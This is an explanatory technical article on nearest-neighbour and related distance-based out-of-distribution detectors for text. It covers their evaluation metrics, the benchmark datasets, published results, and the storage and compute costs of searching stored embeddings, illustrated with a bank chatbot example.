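# The cost of distance-based out-of-distribution detection in language models, and how to reduce it

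## What an out-of-distribution detector for text does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was built to handle. A text classifier with a fixed list of topics assigns one to every message, even a message that fits none. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such messages so that the system can decline, ask again or hand over to a person. Distance-based detectors turn each text into a vector of numbers and measure how far it lies from the vectors of familiar texts. The simplest ones store every familiar example, so memory use and search time grow with the amount of data.

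Developers of a bank's chat assistant might train a classifier on thousands of customer questions sorted into intents, the things a customer may want, such as reporting a lost card or finding out why a top-up failed. If a customer asks why the leaves on her tomato plants are turning yellow, the classifier has no intent for gardening but must still pick one, so she may get instructions for ordering a new card. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) measured how often such errors occur. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on 150 intents. It classified 96% of supported queries correctly, but a threshold on its confidence caught only 52% of unsupported ones. They considered missing an unsupported query worse than a false alarm, because the user gets a completely wrong answer instead of just a request to try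 again.

The bank's collected questions are the in-distribution (ID) data, and the tomato question is OOD, even though the underlying language model was very likely pretrained on plenty of gardening advice. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) define ID data by the downstream dataset, the one for the task at hand, and explicitly not by the pretraining data. A general-purpose model's pretraining corpus covers nearly every topic, so a detector that treated all of it as ID would accept the tomato question.

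Whoever deploys the system therefore decides which inputs count as OOD. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the definition of "distribution" to each application. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) argues that the field has never properly defined the scope of "semantic shift", the change of category that is supposed to make an input OOD. If the bank's assistant handles only cards, a mortgage question is arguably OOD, but the developers have to decide that themselves because no formula will settle it.

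### From text to decision

An encoder, usually a pretrained language model, first maps the text *x* to an embedding *z* = *E*(*x*), a vector of *d* numbers. The model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and these can be combined or selected in different ways to get one vector for the whole text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) averaged the token vectors in the second-to-last layer of an 82-million-parameter Sentence-BERT model. Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa's vector for the token that marks the beginning of the text. The base version of RoBERTa has *d* = 768.

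A scoring function then reduces the embedding to a single OOD score *s*(*z*). For a nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector this is the distance from *z* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the stored ID embeddings. The last step is a comparison with a threshold τ:

flag *x* as OOD if *s*(*E*(*x*)) > τ, and accept it otherwise.

Many papers flip the sign so that high scores mean familiar inputs, which changes nothing of substance.

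The bank has no representative sample of all the irrelevant things people may type, so it has to set the threshold τ without one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), whose experiments are on images, sets the threshold from ID data alone, typically so that 95% of ID inputs pass. The bank could do the same by scoring 1,000 genuine questions that it had kept out of the stored set, sorting the scores from lowest to highest, and putting τ just above the 950th. It can then expect to reject about one genuine question in twenty. To find out how many tomato questions will get through, it has to test the detector on them.

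### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose that test consists of 20 banking questions and 20 questions the assistant does not support, and that the detector gives them these scores:

| OOD score | Banking questions (ID) | Unsupported questions (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input. The 20 unsupported questions and 20 banking questions here form 400 pairs. Each of the 18 unsupported questions at 0.6 outscores 19 banking questions, which makes 342 pairs. The one at 0.3 outscores 12 and the one at 0.1 outscores none, so the total is 354 of 400, or 88.5%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline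 for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that AUROC stays the same whichever class one calls positive.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, depends on which class is treated as positive. It is the share of the negative class that the detector gets wrong when the threshold is set so that it gets 95% of the positive class right. If ID is the positive class, accepting 19 of the 20 banking questions means accepting every score up to 0.4. This also accepts two unsupported questions, so FPR95 is 10%. If OOD is the positive class, with the same detector and scores, catching 19 of the 20 unsupported questions means flagging every score from 0.3 upwards. This also flags eight banking questions, so FPR95 is 40%.

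The name FPR95 is used for two different measures. Sun and colleagues use it for the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when 95% of ID inputs pass. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the usual practice, and Uppaal and colleagues follow it. Gulati and colleagues treat OOD as positive and use FPR95 for the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 11.07% for a nearest-neighbour detector on small images, and Gulati and colleagues report 10.90% for one on assistant queries. These figures are not comparable, because they count opposite mistakes on different kinds of data.

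Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in real use. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages to the bank are OOD, and the detector in the table runs at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. It catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 495 banking questions, so only about 15% of its flags are right, even though its AUROC is 88.5%.

### Far and near

The tomato question is an easy case because almost everything about it differs from the bank's data. Researchers call an input from another domain far OOD. A near-OOD input belongs to an unseen class within the same domain, such as a customer's report that a cash machine has kept their card, if the developers never made an intent for that. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) and the image benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) both make roughly this distinction. Text can also show what Uppaal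 and colleagues call background shift, where the domain or style changes but the classes stay the same, as when a customer reports a lost card in heavy slang. Lang and colleagues mostly leave such inputs aside, and the bank would presumably want to answer them.

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, tested a problem very similar to the bank's. They trained RoBERTa on ten banking intents with five examples of each, and flagged queries on which the classifier had low confidence. The detector caught 97% of queries from outside the domain and 78% of requests for banking services that the system did not support. (The paper calls the unsupported banking requests "ID-OOS", where ID means "in-domain", but they are near OOD in the terms used here.) Shared vocabulary alone does not explain the errors, because the classifier still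 misclassified most of the confusing pairs, often with high confidence, when the words that confusable intents had in common were masked.

Distance-based detectors have the same weakness, and it can be far more severe. Uppaal and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour detector on RoBERTa embeddings without fine-tuning. With newsgroup posts as ID data and seven other text datasets as OOD, it wrongly accepted none of the OOD texts in six pairings and 1.9% in the seventh. They then split a single news dataset into familiar and unfamiliar categories, and the detector accepted 84.5% of the unfamiliar texts. Fine-tuning the encoder on the ID classes reduced that to 46.5%, but in one of the seven earlier pairings it raised the share of OOD texts accepted from zero to 41%.

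Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *CED*, attribute the difficulty to overlap, since texts from one domain land in the same region of the embedding space whether or not their class is familiar. The amount of overlap depends heavily on the encoder. On banking queries with unseen intents, their nearest-neighbour baseline had an FPR95 of 89% with RoBERTa, 92% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 29% with an OpenAI model made for embeddings. They take their metrics from work that counts accepted OOD inputs as false positives. Saving money on the comparison step does not make up for poor embeddings.

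### Detectors that need labels and detectors that do not

The bank's developers sorted their questions by intent, but many collections have no such labels. Gulati and colleagues divide detectors by whether they use labels. A label-blind detector such as kNN needs only the ID texts, while a label-aware one also needs each text's class, for example to compute a separate centre for every intent. Lang and colleagues found that research on language had rarely studied the unlabelled setting.

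In their main comparison, Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder to classify the ID texts and then gave its embeddings to both groups of detectors. Even the label-blind detectors therefore depended indirectly on labels, because the fine-tuning had shaped the space in which they measured distance. Gulati and colleagues also tested embeddings from the pretrained encoder, without fine-tuning, and those results are a better guide for someone who has no labels.

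Label-free detection may be unreliable when ID and OOD inputs share most of their features. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) notes that many label-free methods do well on the usual far and near benchmarks, which are mostly image datasets, but argues that ID and OOD inputs overlap too little in these benchmarks to give assurance in such cases. Its example is photographs of the same face with different expressions, some familiar and some not. A bank that supports queries about lost cards but not swallowed ones faces a rather similar problem.

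Some label-aware detectors read nothing but the classifier's output, and so they store no examples:

- **Maximum softmax probability.** A classifier produces one number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel take the largest probability as a measure of familiarity and flag the input when it is low. The probability is a poor measure of confidence in itself (random noise got an average of 91% from their classifier of handwritten digits), but it does tend to be lower for OOD inputs.
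- **Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits *f*<sub>i</sub> at once, through *E* = −*T* log Σ exp(*f*<sub>i</sub>/*T*), where *T* is a constant called the temperature, and flag inputs with high energy. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, and energy keeps it. In their example two images, one ID and one OOD, had nearly equal softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

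Either score adds negligible time because the classifier computes its logits anyway, so Gulati and colleagues left both out of their timing tests. However, these detectors require labeled data and a trained classifier, and in Gulati and colleagues' comparison on text, they mostly separated ID from OOD less well than the distance-based ones.

### Four text datasets

Much of the evidence on text comes from four public datasets. The sizes below are from the split Gulati and colleagues used, before they set any classes aside as OOD.

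| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Short queries to an assistant | 150 | 15,000 | 5,500 |
| Banking77 | Customer questions to a bank | 77 | 9,002 | 3,080 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to online discussion groups | 20 | 15,076 | 1,885 |
| AG News | News items | 4 | 112,800 | 7,600 |

CLINC150, a dataset by Larson and colleagues, has 22,500 supported queries from ten domains and 1,200 unsupported queries, written by crowd workers, that fit none of the 150 intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Larson and colleagues describe the unsupported queries as close in style, and often in topic, to the supported ones. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the unsupported queries and found only four that had anything to do with banking. Both descriptions can be true because some of these queries are near OOD for an assistant that covers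 ten domains, even though nearly all of them are far OOD for a bank's assistant.

Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released Banking77, a dataset of 13,083 questions in a single domain, in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. Its intents are fine-grained and some partly overlap, such as a failed top-up and a reverted top-up. The dataset has no OOD questions, so researchers leave some intents out of training and use them as the OOD class at test time. This tests near-OOD detection. Recent papers still use both datasets. *DROID* (2025) tests its detector on Banking77 with 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents known, and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses the CLINC150 test set, including its unsupported queries.

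20 Newsgroups has about 18,000 posts on subjects such as politics, religion and science. AG News sorts news into four broad topics. Gulati and colleagues held out whole classes from both datasets as OOD data, so any oddities in the labels affect their results. One post labeled OOD came from a medical group but offered amplifier boards for sale at $20, and the ID data included a group for classified advertisements. A detector that accepts this post is marked wrong, even though the post resembles the ID data.

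Holding out classes also shrinks the reference set, the stored ID examples that a detector compares new inputs with. The reference set has roughly 2,250 examples when a quarter of the Banking77 intents are used as ID data, and about 56,000 when half of the AG News classes are. A bank that logs its customers' questions for a year could easily have more.

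## Nearest-neighbour detectors and why they keep every example

A kNN detector compares each new message with the bank's stored questions without first condensing them. The idea is old in anomaly detection. Sun and colleagues showed on images that it could work for OOD detection with deep networks, and other researchers then applied it to text.

### Computing the score

The method has four steps:

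1. Run every ID example through the encoder once and store the embeddings.
2. Divide each embedding by its own length, so that all of them have length one.
3. Embed and scale a new input in the same way, measure its straight-line distance to every stored embedding, and take the *k*-th smallest distance, *r*<sub>k</sub>.
4. Flag the input if *r*<sub>k</sub> exceeds the threshold τ, which comes from ID data alone.

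Suppose the bank's encoder produced only two numbers per text and the bank had stored four questions. A customer asks about a lost card, and the question's embedding is (21, 20), which becomes (0.72, 0.69) when scaled to length one. Another customer asks about tomato plants, and that question's embedding is (0.8, −0.6), which already has length one.

| Stored question | Embedding | Scaled to length one | Distance from card question | Distance from tomato question |
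|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 8) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.17 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (12, 9) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| 3 | (7, 24) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| 4 | (0, 5) | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.79 | 1.79 |

With *k* = 2, the card question scores 0.17 and the tomato question scores 1.41. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the card question and flag the tomato question.

Without the scaling, the detector would wrongly rate the tomato question as more familiar than the card question, because the second-smallest distance between the original vectors is 10.0 for the tomato question and 14.6 for the card question. The card question's embedding is long, which puts it far from all the others, including those that point in almost the same direction. Sun and colleagues saw this pattern in real image embeddings, where ID images tended to have longer vectors than OOD ones. On ImageNet, a collection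 of photographs in 1,000 classes, scaling cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from about 99% to 38.5% when the detector was set to accept 95% of ID images.

The choice of *k* is a compromise. With *k* = 1, a single stored example that doesn't belong makes every input near it look familiar. If *k* is larger than the number of examples in a class, even an ordinary input's *k*-th neighbour must come from another class. Sun and colleagues chose *k* by validation, using 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet. For text, Uppaal and colleagues found *k* = 1 consistently best. On newsgroup posts, their fine-tuned detectors performed well until *k* reached the size of a class, roughly 400 to 600 posts. The pretrained encoder had no such limit, because its embeddings of the posts did not form separate class clusters.

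### From distance to density

The *k*-th distance measures how densely the ID examples are packed around an input. The smallest region around the scaled embedding *z* that reaches the *k*-th nearest example holds *k* of the *N* stored examples, so roughly *k*/*N* of all ID data should fall there. Dividing that fraction by the size of the region gives an estimate of the density.

Embeddings of length one lie on the surface of a sphere in *d* dimensions, and the surface itself has *d* − 1 dimensions. A small region of radius *r* on it therefore has a size of about *c r*<sup>*d*−1</sup>, where *c* depends only on *d*. The density estimate is

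*p̂*(*z*) = *k* / (*c N r*<sub>k</sub><sup>*d*−1</sup>).

In the two-dimensional example, the "surface" is a circle, and *c* is 2 because the region extends a distance *r* to either side. The density estimate is 2 / (2 × 4 × 0.17), or about 1.5, for the card question and about 0.2 for the tomato question. Since *k*, *N* and *d* are the same for every input, a longer distance always means a lower density, so a threshold on distance is equivalent to a threshold on density.

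The estimate is useful for ranking inputs, which is all a detector needs, but for little else. With 768 dimensions, a distance that is 1% longer lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 2,000. The estimate converges to the true density as the data grow, but the error bound that Sun and colleagues quote contains the term (*k*/*N*)<sup>1/(*d*−1)</sup>. For *k* = 10, 15,000 stored texts and 768 dimensions, that term is 0.99, and no realistic amount of data would make it small. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer than 768 directions, which would help.

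### What the theorem proves

Sun and colleagues also prove a theorem about when thresholding this distance is the right decision. They assume that a share ε of incoming inputs is OOD. They also assume that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere the ID density is below some cut-off, and never appear where it is above. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is ID is then

*P*(ID | *z*) = (1 − ε) *p*<sub>in</sub>(*z*) / [(1 − ε) *p*<sub>in</sub>(*z*) + ε *p*<sub>out</sub>(*z*)].

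An ideal classifier would accept the input when this probability is at least some value β. By the theorem, the kNN detector with a matching τ makes the same decisions as this classifier does when it uses the estimated densities.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because the proof sets the density cut-off for OOD inputs to the value that makes the theorem true, so everything beyond τ falls in the OOD region by construction. The theorem also gives no error rate for any real kind of OOD input. It does make clear the assumption behind kNN detectors that nothing is known about OOD inputs except that they occur where ID data are rare.

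*FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) disputes that assumption. In its example, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The value 0 is the most typical ID value, yet its density is ten times higher under the OOD distribution. The value 1 is less typical of ID data but practically never OOD. A detector that estimates only ID density would therefore wrongly rate 1 as more likely to be OOD than 0.

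### Why the examples have to stay

Many detectors can discard the examples once they have fitted a model to them. The usual alternative to kNN scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. It models each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix, so it stores only the class means and that matrix.

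A kNN detector doesn't fit a shape to the examples, so it has nothing to replace them with. The distance *r*<sub>k</sub> depends on where the examples near the new input lie, and nobody knows beforehand where the next input will be. Deleting an example can lengthen a *k*-th distance but never shorten it, and a longer distance makes the detector stricter in that neighbourhood. If the bank deleted its few questions about exchange rates, the detector would probably start flagging customers who ask about them. Questions about lost cards are presumably so numerous that the bank could delete most of them without much effect. On ImageNet, a random 1% of the examples did almost as well as the full set.

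Keeping the examples makes the detector easier to update. If the bank decides to support questions about swallowed cards, it can add a few hundred of them to the reference set and reset the threshold, without refitting a model. But the detector has to compare each new input with individual examples, and *ReMaD* (2026) rules out kNN for its own purposes partly because this can take a lot of computation for large datasets.

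### Does fitting no shape pay off?

In the first comparisons, which used images, kNN did better than the Mahalanobis detector. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their embeddings and found that the classes were not normally distributed, although the Mahalanobis detector assumes they are. With large samples, such a test picks up even harmless departures from normality, so the detection results matter more. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and tested it on five sets of OOD images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, kNN wrongly accepted an average of 29.15% of OOD images, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis. With contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, the figures were 11.07% and 16.52%.

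With ordinary training, Mahalanobis was the better detector on three of the five OOD sets, including photographs of house numbers, where it wrongly accepted 9% of images and kNN accepted 28%. It lost on average because it did very badly on the other two sets, where it accepted 68% and 84% of OOD images and kNN accepted 19% and 48%. kNN helped here in the cases where the Gaussian shape fits badly.

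Some of kNN's advantage may have come from scaling embeddings to length one, which Mahalanobis detectors usually did not do. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) added this scaling and compared detectors on 44 ImageNet models. On average, kNN wrongly accepted 48.9% of OOD images, ordinary Mahalanobis 42.5%, and Mahalanobis with scaling 34.9%. On one contrastively trained network, scaling alone reduced the Mahalanobis figure from 95.5% to 44.5%, slightly better than kNN's 47.0%. Scaling cannot explain all of kNN's advantage, because the Mahalanobis detector in Sun and colleagues' contrastive comparison also scaled its embeddings, and kNN still did better. But the 2022 results no longer show that kNN is the better choice for images in general.

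### Pretrained language models

The earlier kNN results on newsgroup posts and news categories come from a larger comparison by Uppaal and colleagues, who ran the same two detectors on nine pairs of text datasets. They used embeddings from RoBERTa's second-to-last layer, before and after ten epochs of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of OOD texts wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID texts. The first row averages the seven pairs that use newsgroup posts as ID data.

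| ID data and OOD data | kNN, pretrained | Mahalanobis, pretrained | kNN, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; seven other datasets | 0.3 | 0.2 | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| IMDB film reviews; SST-2 film reviews | 21.0 | 0.4 | 74.1 | 61.8 |
| News; news in unfamiliar categories | 84.5 | 93.9 | 46.5 | 46.7 |

In the first row, the choice of detector makes little difference with the pretrained encoder. RoBERTa places all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, well away from the other datasets. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one per class, and OOD texts end up in the gaps between them. Detection got worse as fine-tuning continued, so Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early if one needs both a classifier and a detector.

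The second row is a background shift. Both datasets contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, but from different sources. Here kNN did far worse than Mahalanobis. A likely reason is that plain distance weights every direction equally, so larger, ordinary differences hide a small but unusual shift in a direction where the ID reviews barely vary, while Mahalanobis distance magnifies such a shift.

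Both pretrained detectors fail on unfamiliar news categories. Uppaal and colleagues found that the unfamiliar texts lay only about 0.14 degrees further from their nearest class centre than the familiar ones did. One epoch of fine-tuning raised this difference to about 12 degrees. After the full fine-tuning, the two detectors accepted nearly the same share of OOD texts, but kNN had a higher AUROC, at 92.5% compared with 87.7% for Mahalanobis. This row is the most relevant of the three for the bank, whose hardest inputs are unsupported banking questions.

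### Two relatives that also keep everything

Lin and Gu designed FLatS to avoid assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly. FLatS computes the usual kNN distance to the ID data and subtracts half the kNN distance to a general corpus, English Wikipedia. A text gets a higher OOD score the farther it is from the bank's questions and the closer it is to Wikipedia text.

In this form, FLatS needs a second stored set and a second search for every input, because it also measures the distance to embeddings of the Wikipedia texts. Lin and Gu call the method scalable and efficient, but they base this on earlier work on kNN and don't report the size of the Wikipedia set or any timings. The second set may be avoidable, because detection on CLINC150 still improved when they tried a Mahalanobis score for the general corpus, which needs only a summary of that corpus.

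They tested the detectors on four datasets of user intents, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and reported these AUROC values in per cent:

| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | Banking77 | Snips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 97.53 | 99.67 | 92.74 | 94.44 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.57 | 99.66 | 92.64 | 94.33 |
| Local outlier factor | 97.17 | 97.49 | 92.73 | 94.13 |
| FLatS | 97.80 | 99.83 | 93.85 | 97.98 |

FLatS performed best on all four datasets, but its gain over kNN was large only on Snips. On Banking77 the gain was about one point, perhaps because Wikipedia has little in common with the unsupported banking questions that serve as OOD data. The differences between kNN and Mahalanobis are no larger than the variation between training runs.

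The local outlier factor in the third row is an older method that corrects for uneven density. Suppose the bank's questions about lost cards are nearly identical and lie about 0.05 apart, while its complaints are varied and lie about 0.4 apart. A message 0.3 away from its nearest neighbours is ordinary if they are complaints but unusual if they are lost-card questions. A kNN detector gives the same score in both cases. The local outlier factor divides the average density around the input's neighbours by the density around the input itself, so the result is near 1 for an ordinary input and well above 1 for an outlier. It needs all the stored examples and the density around each of them, which it can compute in advance.

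The correction has not reliably improved detection. On CIFAR-10 images with contrastive training, Sun and colleagues found that the local outlier factor wrongly accepted 40% of OOD images, compared with 11% for kNN. The gap was much smaller in Lin and Gu's tests on text, where the local outlier factor had a lower AUROC than kNN on all four datasets but a slightly better FPR95 on Banking77 and Snips.

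### Newer results on text

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) provides the broadest recent support for kNN on text. It tested ten general-purpose detectors on 33 kinds of text embedding and 12 datasets, each with some classes held out as anomalies. With the best embedding for each dataset, kNN had the highest average AUROC, 90.7%. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the familiar data, came second with 89.7%, and the local outlier factor had 88.2%.

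That comparison makes all the detectors look better than they should, because the embedding was chosen after the results were known. Averaged over all embeddings, kNN scored 77.7%, slightly below the local outlier factor (78.3%) and an autoencoder (78.9%), which is a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar data. The embedding mattered more than the detector, and with BERT embeddings kNN averaged only 69.8%. Mahalanobis distance was not among the ten detectors compared.

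Some distinctions barely affect the distances. When Xiao and Fan treated positive film reviews as familiar and negative ones as anomalies, kNN averaged 57% on the IMDB reviews, not far above guessing. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applied kNN to text embeddings to find toxic content and got an AUROC of 80% to 84%. At the threshold that caught 95% of one class, however, it typically misclassified more than 80% of the other, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless at a strict threshold.

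*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on models that write text instead of classifying it. One model summarised BBC news articles, and the OOD inputs came from other news outlets, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, kNN on the input embeddings let through 60.6% of OOD texts and Mahalanobis 39.7%. On embeddings of the generated summaries, kNN let through slightly fewer than Mahalanobis, 39.0% against 41.5%. On a translation model's input embeddings, both let through about 80%.

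Hofmann and colleagues attribute much of the problem to averaging the token vectors into one vector per text, since two texts with very different tokens can have the same average. Storing more examples cannot recover the information lost in averaging. Their own detector learns how to weight the tokens, and it let through only 4.7% of the OOD texts given to the summarising model. It has as many learned parameters as the Mahalanobis detector's covariance matrix has entries, so its size does not grow with the number of ID texts.

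## How much storage and time the search takes

Whether a kNN detector is expensive depends on which cost one means. Developers have to embed the reference set once, store it, search it for every new input, and update it when the data or the encoder changes. With *N* examples, *d* numbers per embedding and *b* bytes per number, the four costs are:

| Cost | Amount | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | *N* runs of the encoder | Once |
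| Storage | *N* × *d* × *b* bytes | Permanently |
| Search | About *N* × *d* multiplications | For every input |
| Updating | One run of the encoder per added example, or *N* runs if the encoder changes | Occasionally |

For vectors of length one, the squared distance between an input *z* and a stored example *x* is 2 − 2(*z* · *x*). The dot product *z* · *x* takes *d* multiplications, and the detector computes it once for each of the *N* stored examples. It then finds the *k*-th smallest distance, which usually adds little time. Sun and colleagues found that, on images, *k* hardly affected the speed as long as it stayed below about 1,000.

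### From CLINC150 to 100 million documents

CLINC150 has 15,000 training queries, and an encoder like the one Gulati and colleagues used turns each into 768 numbers. The reference set therefore has 11.5 million numbers, which take up 46 MB at 4 bytes each. Searching it takes 11.5 million multiplications for each new query.

An embedding takes 3,072 bytes, far more than the text of a short query, which takes perhaps 100. The embeddings still add little storage compared with the encoder, whose 82 million parameters take up 328 MB at the same precision. The reference set would need about 107,000 examples to become as large as the encoder, slightly fewer than the 112,800 in the full AG News training set.

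The same formulas give the cost of larger reference sets:

| Reference set | Stored vectors | *d* | Storage at 4 bytes per number | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 15,000 | 768 | 46 MB | 11.5 million |
| CLINC150, six layers kept separately | 90,000 | 768 | 276 MB | 69 million |
| AG News, all classes | 112,800 | 768 | 347 MB | 87 million |
| CLINC150, one vector per token | 300,000 | 768 | 922 MB | 4.6 billion |
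| 100 million documents | 100 million | 4,096 | 1.6 TB | 410 billion |

The second row is for detectors that use every layer of the language model. Gulati and colleagues list several for text. A kNN detector that used every layer of a six-layer encoder and searched each one separately would need six times the storage and search time in the first row. Averaging the layers into one vector would bring both back to the first-row figures.

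Keeping a vector for every token takes much more storage and search time. If each query has 20 tokens, storage grows by a factor of 20 and search time by a factor of 400, because each of the 20 tokens in a new query has to be compared with all 300,000 stored tokens. The token-level detector by Hofmann and colleagues avoids this growth because its size is fixed.

The last row is hypothetical, but 4,096 is a common embedding size for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 1.6 TB in that row would fill more than twenty graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each. Using 2 bytes per number would halve the storage. The 2026 paper *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* stored numbers this way for its kNN detectors and still lists memory as a limitation of the method.

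### A measured extreme

Nobody seems to have published timings for an OOD detector that stores billions of text embeddings, but the kNN language model, introduced in *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019), does a similar search. It stores a vector for every token position in a collection of text, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the most similar stored positions and combines the tokens that followed them with the underlying language model's prediction. An OOD detector that keeps a vector per token has the same storage and search requirements.

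WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has 103 million training tokens. With 1,024 numbers per token and 2 bytes per number, the formula gives 211 GB. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) reports an actual size of 200 GB. For a collection of legal texts with 19 million tokens and 1,536 numbers per token, the formula gives 58 GB and the paper reports 55 GB. The largest collection that Khandelwal and colleagues searched had almost 3 billion tokens. It would have needed about 5.9 TB at 2 bytes per number, so they compressed each vector to 64 bytes.

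An exhaustive search of the WikiText-103 vectors would take 105 billion multiplications per predicted token. The language model has 247 million parameters and needs roughly one multiplication for each, so the search would take over 400 times as much arithmetic as the model. Both groups therefore used an index to search only part of the data.

The search was still much slower than the model. He and colleagues ran the model on a graphics card and the search on 32 processor cores:

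| Text | Stored tokens | Tokens per second without search | Tokens per second with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 3,847 | 277 |
| Legal texts | 19 million | 28,000 | 1,052 |

On WikiText-103, the search added about 3.4 milliseconds per token to the 0.26 milliseconds the model took. The compressed vectors in the index give only approximate distances. When a version of the system read the original vectors from disk to compute exact distances, its speed fell below one token per second.

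Khandelwal and colleagues also used the original vectors on WikiText-103, but they report about 25 minutes for 250,000 validation tokens, or roughly 170 tokens per second. Their search was probably this fast because they kept the vectors in memory. A reference set too large for memory can therefore be slow to search even if the amount of arithmetic is acceptable.

### Comparing the search with the encoder

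The detector can't search until the encoder has read the input, so it makes sense to compare the two costs. In a standard transformer, a layer that works with vectors of *d* numbers has about 12*d*<sup>2</sup> weights. About 4*d*<sup>2</sup> of them belong to the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and 8*d*<sup>2</sup> to the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Every token takes one multiplication per weight. An encoder with *L* layers reading *T* tokens therefore needs about 12*Ld*<sup>2</sup>*T* multiplications, and the search needs *Nd*. The two are equal when

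*N* = 12*LdT*.

For a six-layer encoder with *d* = 768 and an input of 20 tokens, this gives *N* = 12 × 6 × 768 × 20, or about 1.1 million examples. (The encoder has 82 million parameters, but only about 42 million of them count here. Most of the others are in a table of token vectors, where the model looks up an entry without multiplying anything. The calculation also leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention mechanism, which add less than 1% for such short inputs.)

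The encoder takes 849 million multiplications and searching CLINC150 takes 11.5 million, so the search adds only 1.4% to the arithmetic. Searching all of AG News would add 10% for 20-token inputs, and less for real news items, which are longer. The bank would need to store over a million questions before the search took more arithmetic than encoding a customer's message.

The break-even point is much higher for large language models. A model with 7 billion weights and *d* = 4,096 needs about 140 billion multiplications to read 20 tokens, as many as a search through 34 million examples. With 200 tokens, the break-even point rises to 340 million examples. Searching the 100 million documents in the earlier table would take about three times as much arithmetic as reading a 20-token question, but only 30% as much as reading a 200-token one.

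This comparison matters most if the system already runs the encoder for another purpose, such as a classifier that uses the same embedding. If the bank had to add a separate encoder for the detector, running that encoder would take most of the detection time, and a faster search would save very little.

### Embedding and updating the reference set

Embedding the reference set takes one run of the encoder per example. For the same encoder and 20-token texts, this requires as many multiplications as about 1.1 million searches through that set, regardless of *N*. Fine-tuning requires more. A training step takes roughly three times the arithmetic of running the encoder, and Gulati and colleagues trained for five epochs (passes through the data), so embedding the same data once would add about 7% to the arithmetic of fine-tuning.

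The one-off embedding step does take a long time for very large collections. If the 100 million documents had 200 tokens each, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> multiplications to embed them. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, would take at least ten days at its theoretical peak speed, and considerably longer in practice.

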